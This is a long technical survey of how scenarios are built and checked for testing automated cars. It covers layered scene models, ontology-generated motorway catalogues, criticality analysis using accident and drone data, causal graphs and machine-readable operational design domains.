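| 2. Equipment | Barriers, signs, markings | Solid lines at the edges, a dashed line between the lanes, crash barriers |
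| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks | None |
| 4. Movable objects | Vehicles and their manoeuvres | A blue car behind a yellow car starts to change lane to the left |
| 5. Environment | Weather, season, time of day | Normal weather |

Schuldt put markings in the same layer as the road. In the follow-up paper, Bagschik and colleagues explain that they separated equipment from the road so that the program could place different signs and barriers on the same stretch. They assumed that a new speed limit makes a new scenario for a vehicle that has to perceive and interpret signs, even if the road and traffic stay the same.

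The third layer existed only as a concept. Germany has detailed rules for marking and securing roadworks, but the researchers had not yet modelled them, so none of their catalogues contains roadworks. The two papers also define this layer differently. In the English text, a temporary change lasts up to one day, and anything longer can be modelled as infrastructure. The diagram in the German sequel gives a duration of more than one day, so a week of roadworks would belong to the third layer there but to the infrastructure under the English definition.

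In *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020), Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues complained that researchers kept moving items between layers and renaming them, and that nobody had justified the one-day limit. They looked for a better limit in German regulations and found a category for temporary markings that last longer than 180 days and a three-month threshold for temporary buildings. They concluded that engineers should decide case by case.

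By then, other researchers had added a sixth layer for digital information. It contains messages between vehicles, mobile network coverage and the current state of traffic lights and variable signs. In Scholtes and colleagues' version, a traffic light belongs to the first layer and its colour to the sixth. A tree beside the road is in the second layer while it stands, in the fourth while it falls, and in the third if it lies on the road for the whole scenario. These distinctions let engineers reuse the same road with different events.

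### Generating the scenes

The program builds scenes from the road upwards. It first assembles every permitted layout from the mandatory and optional elements in the first two layers. For example, if a barrier and an embankment are both optional on an RQ 31 road, and the speed limit can be 100 km/h, 120 km/h or absent, these options alone give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 layouts.

Each layout is still only a list of parts. The program then arranges the parts in space, and the reasoner infers which elements are to the left or right of each other and which are in front or behind, but only for direct neighbours. In the sequel, the program arranges the lanes first, then the hard shoulder and edge strips, and finally the optional elements.

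Each lane then gets a set number of vehicle positions. The hard shoulder gets none, so the catalogue cannot include a broken-down car or the unmanned truck there. Bagschik and colleagues mention stationary vehicles on the hard shoulder as a possible extension.

The program then places the vehicles on these positions in every possible way and removes duplicates, such as scenes that differ only by a swap of two cars. Swapping a car and a truck gives a new scene. If three vehicles can each be a car or a truck, there are four possible combinations, from three cars to three trucks.

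The reasoner then works out what each vehicle could do, choosing from the six manoeuvres already used to count scenes. In an example from the sequel, one car is driving behind another. The front car can only stay in its lane, because the manoeuvre rules include the duty to keep right. The car behind can follow it, approach it or change lane to the left. The rules therefore allow three of the 36 possible combinations of manoeuvres for the two cars.

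Finally, the program removes combinations that break a traffic rule or are invalid in normal driving, and copies each remaining scene for each kind of weather. The researchers planned to let rain change the speed limit or rule out certain manoeuvres. In the first version, however, the weather does not affect the traffic, so adding more kinds of weather makes the catalogue longer without adding any new traffic situations.

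### From 18,144 combinations to 1,016 scenes

The first ontology contained 284 classes, 762 logical axioms (statements about the classes and their relations) and 75 if-then rules. For three cars on a three-lane motorway, with three positions per lane and good weather, it produced 1,016 scenes. The counting formula gave an upper bound of 18,144, so the rules removed about 94% of the combinations. Three cars can occupy nine positions in 84 ways. With six manoeuvres available to each car, each arrangement would have 216 combinations of manoeuvres. The rules left about 12 on average, roughly as many as if each car had two or three manoeuvres to choose from.

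The 17,128 missing combinations are harder to identify. The same group published how many events each rule removed for the truck's database, but they give no such breakdown here, so readers cannot tell which scenes were physically impossible, which were illegal and which were merely unwanted in a catalogue of normal driving. The only figure they give for a single step is that the catalogue would be "more than three times larger" with duplicates. For three cars of the same class, the factor should be six, because three labels can be assigned in six ways.

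In a separate run without vehicles, the program generated 652 motorway layouts. If each allowed 1,016 scenes, there would be about 662,000 scenes. This figure only illustrates the scale, because a two-lane road has fewer positions than a four-lane road, and an overtaking ban removes manoeuvres. But it shows why Bagschik and colleagues did not want anyone to have to read the whole catalogue, since at one minute per scene, a reviewer working 1,600 hours a year would need almost seven years.

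### Settings for detail, and a second scene

In the sequel, the user controls the size of the catalogue with four settings, including the number of vehicles and the number of positions per lane. Another setting, complexity, determines what the program includes. At low complexity, the program generates only cars on stretches without junctions. At higher complexity, it adds trucks, buses, and cross-sections for bridges and tunnels.

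The fourth setting, abstraction, determines how finely the program varies the elements it includes. At the highest abstraction, every road has two lanes and flexible barriers. At lower abstraction, the program adds three-lane roads and rigid barriers. Where it does not vary a class, it uses a standard representative. In one example, the cross-section RQ 31 represents all roads of design class 1, and RQ 25 represents those of design class 3. At a more detailed setting, the program generates all the cross-sections in both classes.

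These settings are a form of sampling, since they select a few roads to represent many. Bagschik and colleagues suggest choosing the standard representatives by statistical analysis or by their particular importance for the scenarios. Both criteria are reasonable, but they will often lead to different choices because the most common road is rarely the most difficult. The same ontology can produce a short or a long catalogue depending on the settings, so developers who report the number of generated scenarios should also report the settings.

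The sequel also turns each scene into a short scenario by adding an end scene. The starting scene lists every manoeuvre open to each vehicle. The program selects one manoeuvre per vehicle, which determines their relative speeds. If the rear car follows the front car, their speeds are equal. If the rear car approaches or moves out to overtake, it is faster. The slowest vehicle then moves forward by one position and faster vehicles by more.

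Suppose the rear car starts on position 1 and the front car on position 3 of the same lane. If the rear car follows, they end on positions 2 and 4. If it approaches, it moves forward two positions, and they end on 3 and 4. But if the front car had started on position 2, both cars would end on position 3, and the program would mark the end scene as invalid because they collide.

Like other functional scenarios, these contain no actual speeds. They state only which vehicle is faster.

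The program generated 12,475 scenarios on several cross-sections, using four vehicles and four positions per lane. By comparison, the counting formula gives an upper bound of 641,520 starting scenes for four cars on a single three-lane road. Bagschik and colleagues write that they could increase the number of scenarios almost at will by varying the infrastructure or adding vehicles.

### Reviewing the rules instead of the scenes

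According to Bagschik and colleagues, the main advantage of their method is that engineers would need to check only the knowledge base, not the thousands of scenes generated from it. They argue that if the elements in the ontology are correct, the program will also combine them correctly in the catalogue.

This is convincing for finding omissions, because it is easier to see that a list of six manoeuvres lacks an emergency stop than to notice that none of 1,016 scenes contains one. In the paper's own list of manoeuvres, the researchers announce nine but name eight, a discrepancy that is easy to spot because the list is short.

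The saving in effort grows with the size of the catalogue. The first ontology has more than a thousand classes, axioms and rules, about as many as there are scenes in the three-car example. An if-then rule with several conditions is also harder to judge than a picture of three cars on a road. But the same rules apply to all 652 layouts and to any number of vehicles.

The argument is weaker for errors in the rules. A reasoner would detect a contradiction, such as an RQ 31 road with both exactly two and exactly three lanes per direction, but not a false statement that contradicts nothing else. Human reviewers would normally compare such a statement with its source, but the source can be wrong too. The circular from the Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern corrects the RAA's summary table, which gave the wrong minimum curve radius for two design classes and the wrong maximum gradient for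 one. A reviewer who checked an engineer's copy against the uncorrected table would miss these errors.

Even an accurate copy of the guideline may also differ from actual roads, because the RAA governs new and rebuilt motorways and older ones remain in use. A drawing of the Munich–Berlin motorway, Regierung von Mittelfranken's *Regelquerschnitt RQ 29,5*, shows an existing carriageway with a 2.5 m hard shoulder, half a metre narrower than on RQ 31. The sequel's diagram of road types does not include this cross-section.

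A correct knowledge base produces correct scenes only if the program that reads it works. For the sequel, Bagschik and colleagues checked 700 of the 12,475 scenarios one by one, concentrating on those with complex roads or interactions. This is a sensible way to look for faults in the program, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole catalogue. If they had chosen the 700 at random and found no errors, up to about 50 of the scenarios could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. They also compared the scenarios with the ontology, not with real traffic, so the check could not reveal gaps in the ontology.

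The next step, converting the scenarios for a simulator, adds knowledge that reviewers of the ontology would not see. Menzel and colleagues wrote a program that assigns parameters to every word, such as a width to "lane" and a speed to "car", and then calculates permitted values. A hilltop, for example, cannot have just any length. If the road's gradient changes from n₁ to n₂ per cent over a crest with radius H, the distance from the start of the crest to the point where the two slopes would meet is

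T = (H/2) · |n₂ − n₁| / 100

With a radius of 13,000 m and a change from 2% uphill to 2% downhill, T is 260 m. If a programmer entered this formula incorrectly, every hill in the simulation would be wrong even though the ontology was correct.

Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote this knowledge directly into the source code, and recommend modelling it explicitly, for example in another ontology. Their group had criticised the truck's database for the same problem. The ontology solved this problem for the scenes, but the problem recurred in the next step, when the scenes were converted.

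They generated more than 10,000 scenarios to test the conversion, too many to check by hand, so they defined nine test goals and selected 30 scenarios to cover them. All 30 behaved as described in the simulator. They also checked five roads and compared six scenario files with the format's specification. The German version, *Detaillierung einer stichwortbasierten Szenariobeschreibung für die Durchführung in der Simulation*, adds that they selected the test cases based on their own experience, so deciding which results to examine still relied on expert judgement, although the generation was automated.

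For roads, five examples were enough because each scenario had only one road section, and the properties of a single section are independent in the simulator's format. Using single sections made the check easier but left out every place where one section meets the next, such as the end of a lane. Menzel and colleagues expected explicit modelling to matter more in cities and once one of the vehicles is the system under test. All vehicles in their simulations followed a script, but an automated car may brake or change lane at points not planned in the scenario.

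Engineers can therefore review the knowledge base instead of searching the catalogue for missing elements, but they still need to test the programs that generate and convert the catalogue. Neither the review nor the tests show whether the rules match real roads and drivers. Bagschik and colleagues recommend combining their method with an analysis of real-world data. This recommendation is more cautious than their conclusion that engineers need to review "only the modeled knowledge base".

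### The conflicts that normal driving leaves out

Because both versions of the catalogue are meant to describe normal driving, the program's rules also exclude manoeuvres that conflict. In the sequel, Bagschik and colleagues name two groups of missing scenarios: those in which vehicles' paths cross, and those with unexpected actions, such as a sudden lane change that violates the duty to keep right. A developer can do without these scenarios when testing whether a car drives smoothly, but they are among the most important for safety tests.

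On a three-lane motorway, two cars may try to move into the same free space in the middle lane, one from the right-hand lane and one from the left. Each manoeuvre is permitted if the other car stays where it is. The program therefore keeps the two scenes in which only one car changes lane and deletes the one in which both move at once, where an automated car would have to notice the other driver and give up its manoeuvre.

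Bagschik and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to create critical scenarios later by choosing short distances and large differences in speed. This works for a car approaching a slower one, because the catalogue already contains that scenario and only the values need to change. It does not work for the two cars moving into the same space, because in every remaining scenario at least one of them does something else, and choosing different speeds cannot add the missing lane change.

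Their second remedy, changing the rules of the ontology, would restore the scene. Because the rules are explicit, other engineers could also see what had changed. But someone has to know that the scene is missing and that safety tests need it, which would not be clear from a catalogue labelled simply "German motorways". It would be safer to keep conflicting scenes and label them, so that engineers designing for comfort could filter them out and those testing safety could select them. The program in the sequel already marks end scenes with collisions as invalid, so the information needed for the label is available at that stage.

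In *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023), Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner argue that an ontology should describe road users' actions explicitly, because a right-of-way rule does not ensure that everyone obeys it. Truck drivers may also ignore an overtaking ban. Menzel and colleagues likewise warn that engineers must choose constraints carefully to exclude only irrelevant scenarios.

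### What later ontologies changed

Later researchers kept using machine-readable traffic models but adapted them to different purposes. Zipfl and colleagues compare 19 ontologies and find a trade-off between detail and the number of combinations. The ontology by Klück and colleagues, for example, describes a road surface only as dry, slippery or icy, because their algorithm needs a small set of values to combine. The algorithm then selects tests that cover combinations of a few parameters at a time, instead of generating everything the rules permit.

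Feilhauer's ontology is the most detailed in the comparison. It gives exact positions for roads and roadside objects, and describes the area in which each vehicle may move instead of fixing its path. Vehicles can therefore change lane or adjust their speed during the test, which makes the model suitable for testing how an automated car plans its route through traffic. Bagschik and colleagues' ontology is more abstract and, according to Zipfl and colleagues, position is its only measure of a vehicle's state. Chen and Kloul stayed closer to the Braunschweig approach, using separate ontologies for the motorway, the weather and the vehicles, with logical rules for how these affect each other.

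Bogdoll and colleagues addressed the rare and difficult cases that a catalogue of normal driving omits. They designed an ontology to represent any such case described in the research literature, and their software converts each description into a simulation file. People supply the unusual events, and the ontology gives them a consistent way to describe those events. This makes known cases easier to reuse but does not reveal cases that nobody has thought of.

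*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), by Westhofen and colleagues, returns to the older approach of reasoning from a scene to the danger in it. They built an ontology of urban traffic on the six-layer model and used a reasoner to recognise critical situations in traffic scenes. The rules of the motorway catalogue, by contrast, had removed conflicting manoeuvres before anyone could assess them.

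## Expert knowledge where guidelines are silent or roads depart from them

Bagschik and colleagues had experts connect guidelines that cover different parts of the road, such as those for speed limits and for the number of lanes, when building the motorway ontology. The experts also added what the guidelines leave out, such as roads that deviate from them and objects or combinations that are possible but very unlikely.

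Another engineer can check a link between two guidelines against their texts, but has no text against which to check the experts' additions. Among these additions, Bagschik and colleagues single out chains of events that end in a dilemma, where every action open to the vehicle may cause harm. For example, a lorry sheds part of its load while a car in the next lane blocks the way round it and someone is standing on the hard shoulder beside a broken-down van. A designer who knows how the chain began can intervene earlier, perhaps by requiring a larger gap behind loaded lorries. Bagschik and colleagues therefore consider the causes of such chains important for setting the system's limits and developing its safety concept.

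They also acknowledge that their ontology ignores the size of vehicles and omits roads that do not quite follow the guidelines. They write that only real-world data can identify these layouts, which engineers can then turn into new rules. This claim is probably too strict, since the engineers who maintain an old carriageway with a narrow hard shoulder know about it without any recordings, although no single group of experts knows every such road.

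### A list that begins where the guidelines stop

Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), published a long list of factors they had found relevant while working on autonomous vehicles. The US road safety agency NHTSA had described an operational design domain by road type, geography, speed range, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience, the "other" constraints were numerous and hard to list without having worked on such vehicles. Their own list has 50 entries on four axes:

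| Axis | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 8 | Blue stop signs, lanes that change direction by time of day, temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation |
| Objects and events | 17 | Funeral processions, street dining, draft animals, low-flying aircraft, a bouncing drink can |
| Manoeuvres | 4 | Parking, going through a car wash, moving to a new owner or region |
| Fault management | 21 | Smashed insects on a sensor, a half-full tanker, outdated maps |

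Many of these entries could never appear in a road guideline because they describe what people do in spite of the rules. One is the parking chair, which residents of some American cities put in the road to reserve a space. Koopman and Fratrik class it as common rule-breaking, along with speeding and crossing the road between junctions. Another entry is something that does not move when everyone expects it to, such as a car that remains stationary after the light turns green. The motorway catalogue cannot represent this because its rules specify which manoeuvres a vehicle may perform but not which one other drivers expect.

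The list reflects local customs in Pittsburgh, where Koopman works, and a team in Munich or Jakarta would probably have thought of different ones. *Event Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019), on Koopman's blog, illustrates the section on events with the "Pittsburgh left", in which the first driver at a red light turns left as soon as it changes, ahead of oncoming traffic. The section on objects has a picture of a dinosaur from a local parade.

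Koopman and Fratrik want developers to consider combinations from all four axes. Taking one entry from each gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 combinations, and most entries contain several items. For each combination, the developer must either make the vehicle handle it or declare it outside the intended operating conditions. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely events happen to some vehicle all the time. An event that occurs once per million miles would have happened about 270 times in the 270 million miles that Waymo reports. Developers may still rely on an event being improbable if they justify this rigorously.

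A car still has to recognise situations that its developer excludes from the operating domain. If the developer rules out street festivals, for example, the car must be able to recognise one on a street the map shows as open.

The two researchers call their list "almost certainly incomplete" and offer it as a starting point for a public master list. It contains only what they had come across, and they hoped other companies would add to it so that nobody would have an accident because of a problem someone else had already discovered. They also expect some combinations of factors to be dangerous even when a vehicle handles each factor separately. The four axes overlap, which makes gaps hard to see. When Koopman posted the first part as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) and asked what was missing, a reader suggested malicious exploitation. The full list includes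 attacks on the vehicle, but under events and fault management.

### From a list of dangers to claims that data can test

Koopman and Fratrik do not rank their entries or give evidence for each one. VVM, a German project that Bosch and BMW coordinated, tried to do both for city traffic. Its method comes from *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2021), which defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues. A criticality phenomenon is a factor, or combination of factors, that tends to accompany higher criticality, such as heavy rain or a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car.

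Experts first name a phenomenon they suspect accompanies higher criticality, using guided brainstorming, driving-school material, accident records or videos of near misses. They then define it precisely enough for a computer to find it in data. If it does accompany higher criticality, they propose a causal explanation and test that too. Finally, they derive a safety principle, such as slowing down beside parked cars, and check that it reduces the danger.

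The method assumes that the relevant phenomena are few enough to manage and that each leaves traces in a growing body of data. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) restates both assumptions in its review of the project. If they hold, the experts' list of phenomena should eventually stop growing, because it will explain every dangerous situation in the data.

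The project began with 166 phenomena that matter to human drivers, then turned to those that matter to cameras, radar and lidar. Neurohr and colleagues divide these into limits that even a perfect sensor would have, such as a camera's inability to see through a van, and problems that affect only real sensors, such as sun glare. By March 2022 the database held 299 phenomena, though many are general or specific versions of others, such as "occlusion" and "occluded pedestrian".

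*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, by Westhofen and colleagues, describes how the project made phenomena machine-readable. Their Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.) consists of 26 files, and they used it to define 16 phenomena from the catalogue. One is a cyclist who illegitimately rides over a pedestrian crossing. Under the German traffic code, cyclists have no right of way there unless they dismount. The researchers turned this into a rule with two successive scenes. In the first, the cyclist is somewhere cars may not drive, such as a pavement. In the second, the cyclist is on the crossing, and their path intersects that of a vehicle in the lane.

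Westhofen and colleagues set an upper or lower bound for terms too vague to define exactly. Misconduct, for instance, includes driving at night without lights and the cyclist's offence, but other behaviour may also count. The ontology also does not treat missing information as proof of absence. If a camera fails to recognise someone in a carnival costume, the reasoner does not infer that the street is empty.

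### A hidden pedestrian in accident records

The project examined occlusion, where one object hides another from a road user, in more kinds of data than any other phenomenon. The first was the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), a database of reconstructed accidents. In an early search for 116 of the 166 phenomena, Neurohr (2021), in *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*, found occlusion in 2,701 of 12,394 urban accidents involving a passenger car (21.8%) and took this as a strong indication that occlusion is relevant.

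*Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, by Babisch and colleagues, describes a later search for the same number of phenomena in a larger set of accidents. Neurohr and colleagues report that occlusion was present in 2,978 accidents, or 22.9%. They give the total as 15,417, but their percentages and their breakdown by number of phenomena both fit a total of 12,997.

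In the published counts, road users' planned paths crossed in 2,384 of the 2,978 accidents with occlusion (80%), compared with 48% of those without it. The phi coefficient, which measures association on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.27.

Babisch and colleagues also estimated how many accidents involving each phenomenon occur per kilometre driven. Risk normally depends on how often drivers meet a phenomenon and how often a meeting ends in an accident. The database contains no uneventful journeys, so it cannot supply either figure. But their product is also equal to

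P(phenomenon | accident) · P(accident)

The database provides the share of accidents that involve the phenomenon, and accident and mileage statistics provide the overall rate. For occlusion, the result is 189 injury accidents per billion kilometres, the eighth-highest of the 116. This figure helps decide what to investigate first, and a developer could use it as a benchmark for an automated car. It cannot distinguish a common but mostly harmless phenomenon from a rare but very dangerous one, because both can have the same accident rate.

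### The same phenomenon filmed from above

For ordinary traffic, Westhofen and colleagues used inD, a set of drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four junctions in Aachen. In one recording, a car approaches a junction while parked vehicles hide a pedestrian, and the driver brakes hard when the pedestrian appears. The scenario lasts 6.6 seconds and involves one moving car, one pedestrian and eight parked vehicles.

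A program first calculates from the objects' positions and shapes which of them block the view between others. The reasoner then applies the definitions, classifying the pedestrian as an "occluded pedestrian" because they are hidden from the car, and as having "road access" because they are less than 4 m from a lane. The program and the reasoner run alternately until neither produces a new result.

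In this case they correctly detected that the parked vehicles hid the car and the pedestrian from each other, and that the two had a high relative speed and then came close together. They did not detect strong braking, because the driver braked just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s². Westhofen and colleagues consider this an inherent weakness of yes-or-no definitions, since braking just below the threshold is almost as significant as braking that reaches it.

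They then analysed four scenarios from each junction, which last 180 seconds in total and include 361 road users. Sampling once a second gave 183 scenes, in which the reasoner found 114,922 phenomena, or 628 per scene. Most were trivial. Hidden traffic infrastructure, such as lane markings, made up 76% to 95% of the total at each junction. The researchers also give an average of 1.74 phenomena per road user per scene, but they divided by all 361 road users, only some of whom are in any one scene. Their figures for the individual junctions are roughly ten to thirty times higher.

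With so many findings, the presence of a phenomenon says little about danger. Westhofen and colleagues therefore tested whether occlusion and crossing paths go together for pairs of one car and one pedestrian:

| | Occlusion | No occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 7 | 1 |
| No crossing paths | 846 | 532 |

The phi coefficient is 0.04, which they describe as a minor positive correlation. Even that overstates the evidence, because only eight pairs had crossing paths. If occlusion made no difference, about five of the eight would still have involved it, and seven or more would have done so by chance about one time in eight.

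They also expected crossing paths to follow occlusion more often than precede it. They instead report a result for small distances, which began 0.87 seconds after occlusion on average, with a standard deviation of 5.83 seconds. With so much variation, the average is almost no help in determining which usually comes first.

The accident records and the drone recordings are consistent, because the accident records contain only journeys that ended in an accident, while three minutes of ordinary traffic contain very few conflicts of any kind. Finding out whether occlusion makes conflicts more likely would require many more hours of recordings.

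### Association and cause

Even a strong association would not prove that accidents happen because pedestrians are hidden from drivers. A busy shopping street has more parked vans and more people crossing than a quiet one, so occlusion and accidents would rise together even if occlusion caused no accidents.

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Experts draw a graph in which arrows run from possible causes to their effects. An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible. Omitting an arrow makes the stronger claim that there is no direct influence, which data can show to be wrong.

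The theory distinguishes observing occlusion from bringing it about, which Pearl writes as "do". If the number of pedestrians, z, is the only common cause, then

P(accident | do(occlusion)) = Σ P(accident | occlusion, z) · P(z)

where the sum is over all values of z. The ordinary probability of an accident given occlusion uses P(z | occlusion) as the weight, so crowded streets count for more than their normal share. The "do" version weights each kind of street by how common it is. Its answer is only as good as the graph, since data from the street cannot correct for a common cause that the experts left out.

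Koopmann and colleagues' main example is a slippery road, which they define as one where the coefficient of friction between tyre and road is 0.4 or less. Their graph connects dozens of variables, from air temperature to tyre pressure. One safety principle they derive is that the vehicle should not operate when at least 10 mm of precipitation falls per hour at or below 0 °C. Engineers can use the graph to calculate whether this restriction would make slippery roads rarer or less dangerous for the vehicle. A general rule, such as always keeping 5 m from other road users, might also reduce measured danger, but it would not help a car that skids on an empty road.

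To keep the graph manageable, they assumed that no other vehicle affects the car and that there are no roadworks. Estimating the effects also requires measurements that a drone cannot make, such as tyre temperature and wheel slip. The project did not test safety principles, and Neurohr and colleagues report that this work remained theoretical because they lacked the resources.

### One hundred thousand simulated crossings

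In a simulation, engineers can change what a driver sees without changing anything else. Neurohr and colleagues simulated 100,000 variants of a pedestrian crossing the road ahead of an automated car. The car drove at 2 to 30 km/h and the pedestrian walked or ran at 1 to 10 km/h. They started from positions where they would meet if neither reacted. Parked vehicles stood up to 11 m from the crossing and hid the pedestrian more the closer they were to it. The researchers also varied friction and visibility in fog.

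They then compared variants from the extremes of each range. With good grip, clear air and the parked vehicles at least 8.8 m away, no variant was highly critical. Moving the parked vehicles to within 2.2 m produced highly critical variants, mostly when the car and the pedestrian were both fast. Low friction and fog each had a similar effect, and average criticality was highest when all three conditions were combined. If the values were spread evenly, each comparison used about 800 of the 100,000 variants.

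This is better evidence of cause than the accident records, because the positions of the parked vehicles did not depend on how busy the street was. But it applies to a simple model, in which the pedestrian never looks or stops and the car brakes to a halt as soon as its camera detects someone, wherever that person is. Neurohr and colleagues write that validating a simulation is still an unsolved problem, so they want engineers to establish a causal graph from real data before using simulation to test safety principles.

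The results also depend on how the researchers measure criticality. The four measures they used agreed on the most dangerous variants, in which a fast car and a fast pedestrian meet at the near side of the car, but differed elsewhere. One of them, MerLin, gives each road user a zone of influence and calculates how far the zones overlap. It gave almost the highest possible score to a car that had stopped safely just before the crossing, so experts have to decide whether this was a near miss or a good stop.

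### What experts miss and where they disagree

Bagschik and colleagues credit experts with finding difficult or unlikely scenarios, but describe the way experts create them as "more creative than systematic". An expert who has seen a funeral procession confuse a test car will remember it, but will not work through every combination of lane, vehicle and weather. The experts on the unmanned truck, for example, did not think of the anti-lock brakes until a later round.

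The accident search gives a rough measure of how much the list of phenomena omits. Neurohr and colleagues found none of the phenomena they searched for in 94 of the 12,997 accidents (0.7%). This low share is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the average accident had six phenomena and some of these are as broad as "intersection" or "speed". An accident at a junction therefore counts as covered even if its real cause is missing from the list. The researchers could not find 50 of the 166 phenomena in the database, so the accident records neither support nor refute them.

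The accident records have a more serious limitation for automated cars. Investigators record only accidents with injuries and rely partly on what the people involved remember, so the records leave out near misses and situations that human drivers manage easily but an automated car might not. A list that explained every accident in GIDAS could therefore still omit the costumed pedestrian whom a camera fails to recognise.

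Experts also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Time to collision, one of the most common measures, is the number of seconds until two road users collide if they continue as predicted. According to Neurohr and colleagues, typical thresholds for a critical situation range from one to three seconds, so two teams may classify the same scene differently. Fehnker tried to choose thresholds by personally rating simulated scenes and comparing the ratings with several measures, which worked in one scenario but failed in two others. Neurohr and colleagues recommend asking a larger sample of people, which would also show how much raters differ.

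Asking several teams to analyse the same vehicle would be a more direct test. The number of hazards that only one team found would indicate how many every team missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, from how many animals they catch twice. The estimate of missed hazards would be too low if the teams tended to overlook the same things.

The usual reply to these concerns is that structured methods make experts more thorough and consistent. A shared ontology ensures that two engineers mean the same thing by "pedestrian", and the analysts of the unmanned truck used guide words that made them consider each function in turn. Comparing the list with data adds another check, because an accident that the list doesn't explain shows that the list is incomplete.

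Westhofen and colleagues argued that repeating this process could make the catalogue complete if the number of phenomena is finite. A year later, Neurohr and colleagues claimed more cautiously that the search for new phenomena seems to reach saturation, where more knowledge and data reveal nothing new, but not that a complete catalogue is possible. They called for continued monitoring because new vehicles and regulations can end saturation. Saturation also depends on where the data come from, since recordings from four junctions in Aachen could stop revealing new phenomena without ever including a hurricane evacuation.

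Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied another structured method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to a driverless car and found where omissions can still occur. Analysts using STPA list possible losses and hazards, draw a diagram of the controllers, sensors and actuators, and use guide words to find unsafe commands, such as braking too late. They then describe how each command could come about. Graubohm and colleagues added a final step to identify conditions in the surroundings that could trigger each unsafe command.

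Their example was a car that comes too close to a pedestrian. They listed two behaviours that could lead to this: the car does not brake to a standstill for someone in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby. The guide words apply only to behaviours already on the list, so if the analysts forget one, they will not look for the commands or conditions that could cause it. For example, neither behaviour clearly describes a stationary car that sets off while someone is walking past its bumper.

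STPA helps experts trace causes thoroughly once they have a starting point. Graubohm and colleagues stress that it does not find the hazards themselves, although several publications suggest that it does. A second team could therefore contribute most by listing the hazards and dangerous behaviours before seeing the first team's work.

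## Operating domains that a computer can read, and the tests drawn from them

Experts can assess a few hundred scenes by hand, but sorting thousands automatically requires an operational design domain (ODD) that states the vehicle's limits exactly enough for a program to check each scene against them. The program keeps the scenes that meet the ODD's conditions and sets the rest aside. A limit such as "no more than moderate rain" is too vague, because two engineers may disagree about where moderate rain ends.

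### A small ODD and three scenes

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023). It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy with three branches: scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each branch divides further. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which is described by its lanes and then by their width. An engineer can therefore exclude all junctions with one rule or name a single type of junction. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025) is a British guide to describing operating conditions in this way.

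An ODD assigns permitted or excluded values to these attributes. The motorway pilot from the first section might have this one:

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with at least two lanes in each direction |
| Rain | None, light (up to 2.5 mm per hour) or moderate (up to 7.5 mm per hour) |
| The car's own speed | Up to 130 km/h |
| The car's own speed in moderate rain | Up to 80 km/h |
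| Anything not mentioned | Excluded |

In each of the following scenes, the car is driving at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway:

| Scene | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Light rain | Inside | Every value is permitted |
| Moderate rain | Outside | The speed is too high for this much rain |
| Light rain and fog | Outside | The ODD does not mention fog |

The scene with moderate rain shows why an ODD needs conditional rules. The rain and the speed are each permitted, so a simple list of permitted values would have allowed the scene. Slowing to 80 km/h returns the car to its ODD in the rain, but not in the fog.

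The result for fog depends on the last row of the ODD, which sets restrictive mode. In this mode, anything the ODD does not mention is outside it. In permissive mode it would be inside, and the scene with fog would pass. In the concept paper for its OpenODD format, ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, recommends considering restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole. This is safer because it excludes conditions that nobody thought of.

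Three types of road, four levels of rain, three speed bands (up to 80 km/h, 80 to 130 km/h and above 130 km/h) and fog or no fog make 72 combinations. Filtering by the ODD leaves five of them, or ten in permissive mode.

### OpenODD and Pkl

ASAM (2025) released the first full version of OpenODD in April 2025. Engineers can write an OpenODD description as a spreadsheet, in the YAML data format or in ASAM's existing scenario language, and convert between these forms. The earlier concept paper contains trial rules that resemble English, such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". The paper requires every situation to be either inside or outside the operating domain, so that a program can always decide which it is.

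A program can also compare two ODDs. In an example from ASAM, a city expects automated vehicles to cope with dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle's ODD excludes all four, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. Traffic in the city reaches 60 km/h and the vehicle only 50 km/h, but these speeds need not conflict, because a vehicle can cope with faster traffic without driving that fast itself. A program that compared only the two numbers would wrongly report a conflict, so each limit has to specify whose speed it applies to.

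ODDs must also be combined carefully. The concept paper combines three sets of weather conditions: no storm, no more than light rain, and no snow. A suitable scene must satisfy all three, but one of the paper's two trial notations allows a union instead, which would admit a storm as long as it was not snowing.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the ISO hierarchy into templates that give each attribute a type and a permitted range. They wrote the templates in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring its products. Their example template allows lane speed limits of up to 30. When they entered 31, Pkl rejected the ODD and reported which rule it violated.

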